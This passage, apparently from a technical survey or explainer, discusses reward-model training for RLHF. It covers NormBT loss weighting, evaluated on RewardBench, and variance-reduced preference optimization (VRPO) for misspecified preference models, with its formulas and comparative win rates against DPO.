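These are accuracies on RewardBench. The gains were largest where the two responses had similar representations, as the explanation predicts. Without the running average, the first row's average accuracy dropped to 67.8%, below that of the standard loss, because the typical distance drifts during training and changes the overall size of the updates. Clipping gradients, which leaves the relative weights of the pairs in a batch unchanged, helped less than NormBT.

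NormBT gives more weight to close pairs, which is reasonable when a correct program is paired with a subtly broken one. But when two responses are close because neither is better, the label is nearly random, and the extra weight mostly amplifies label noise. Both training sets contain some pairs of each kind, so results could differ on a noisier dataset.

### An auxiliary preference model

Even with well-balanced updates, the reward model may be unable to represent what people want. Bradley-Terry rules out cyclic preferences, for example. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, call this misspecification and propose variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO) for it. VRPO first fits a more flexible auxiliary model of people's preferences. It then trains the simpler model, which can be a reward model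 or a DPO policy, on

$$\ell(z) \;-\; \bar\ell(y_1,y_2) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{y_1',\,y_2'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\bar\ell(y_1',y_2')\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss with the human label $z$. The second is the loss the auxiliary model predicts for the same pair, averaged over both possible labels. The third is the same prediction for fresh, unlabelled pairs. If the labelled responses also came from the reference policy, the last two terms cancel on average even when the auxiliary model is wrong. These two terms form a control variate, like the policy snapshot in SVRPG.

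VRPO reduces the response part of the variance, rather than the prompt or label part. If the auxiliary model is accurate, subtracting its prediction from the labelled loss leaves only the randomness of the label. Differences between pairs then enter through the third term, which the developer can average over as many fresh pairs as the computing budget allows. Soft labels instead remove the label part and leave the response part.

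This also explains why VRPO lowers the variance of the fitted parameters only under misspecification, as Ye and colleagues prove, and makes no difference in large samples if the simpler model is correct. For DPO, a pair's expected gradient is proportional to $p - q$. A correct model at its optimum has $p = q$ on every pair, so there is no response noise left to remove. A misspecified model's predictions are too high on some pairs and too low on others, and its fitted parameters depend on which pairs the dataset contains.

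The variance here is the spread of the final parameters across possible datasets. Lowering it brings the fit closer to $\bar\theta$, the parameters the simpler model would reach with unlimited data. For the expected shortfall in true reward compared with the best policy, Ye and colleagues derive

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{shortfall}] \approx \text{shortfall}(\bar\theta) + \mathrm{tr}\big(\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)\,H\big)$$

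where $\hat\theta$ is the fitted parameters and $H$ measures how sharply the true expected reward falls off around $\bar\theta$. VRPO shrinks the second term. The first is the cost of using a model that can't represent people's preferences, and it is the same with or without VRPO.

On Anthropic's dialogue data, a GPT model preferred VRPO's answers to DPO's in 78% to 81% of comparisons, depending on the sampling temperature. It preferred VRPO's answers to those of Dr. DPO, a robust variant of DPO and the strongest of nine baselines, in 53% to 64%. VRPO used a hinge loss in these runs, but the choice of loss doesn't explain the gain, because VRPO also beat DPO trained with the same loss in 81% to 84% of comparisons.

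The auxiliary model and the fresh responses might explain more of VRPO's advantage over DPO than the variance formula does. The main comparisons lack a useful control, which would train the simpler model directly on fresh pairs labelled by the auxiliary model, without the correction terms. The reference policy also matters. On Reddit summaries, where the available reference policy differed from the one behind the data, VRPO still won more than half of its comparisons with DPO, but by a smaller margin.
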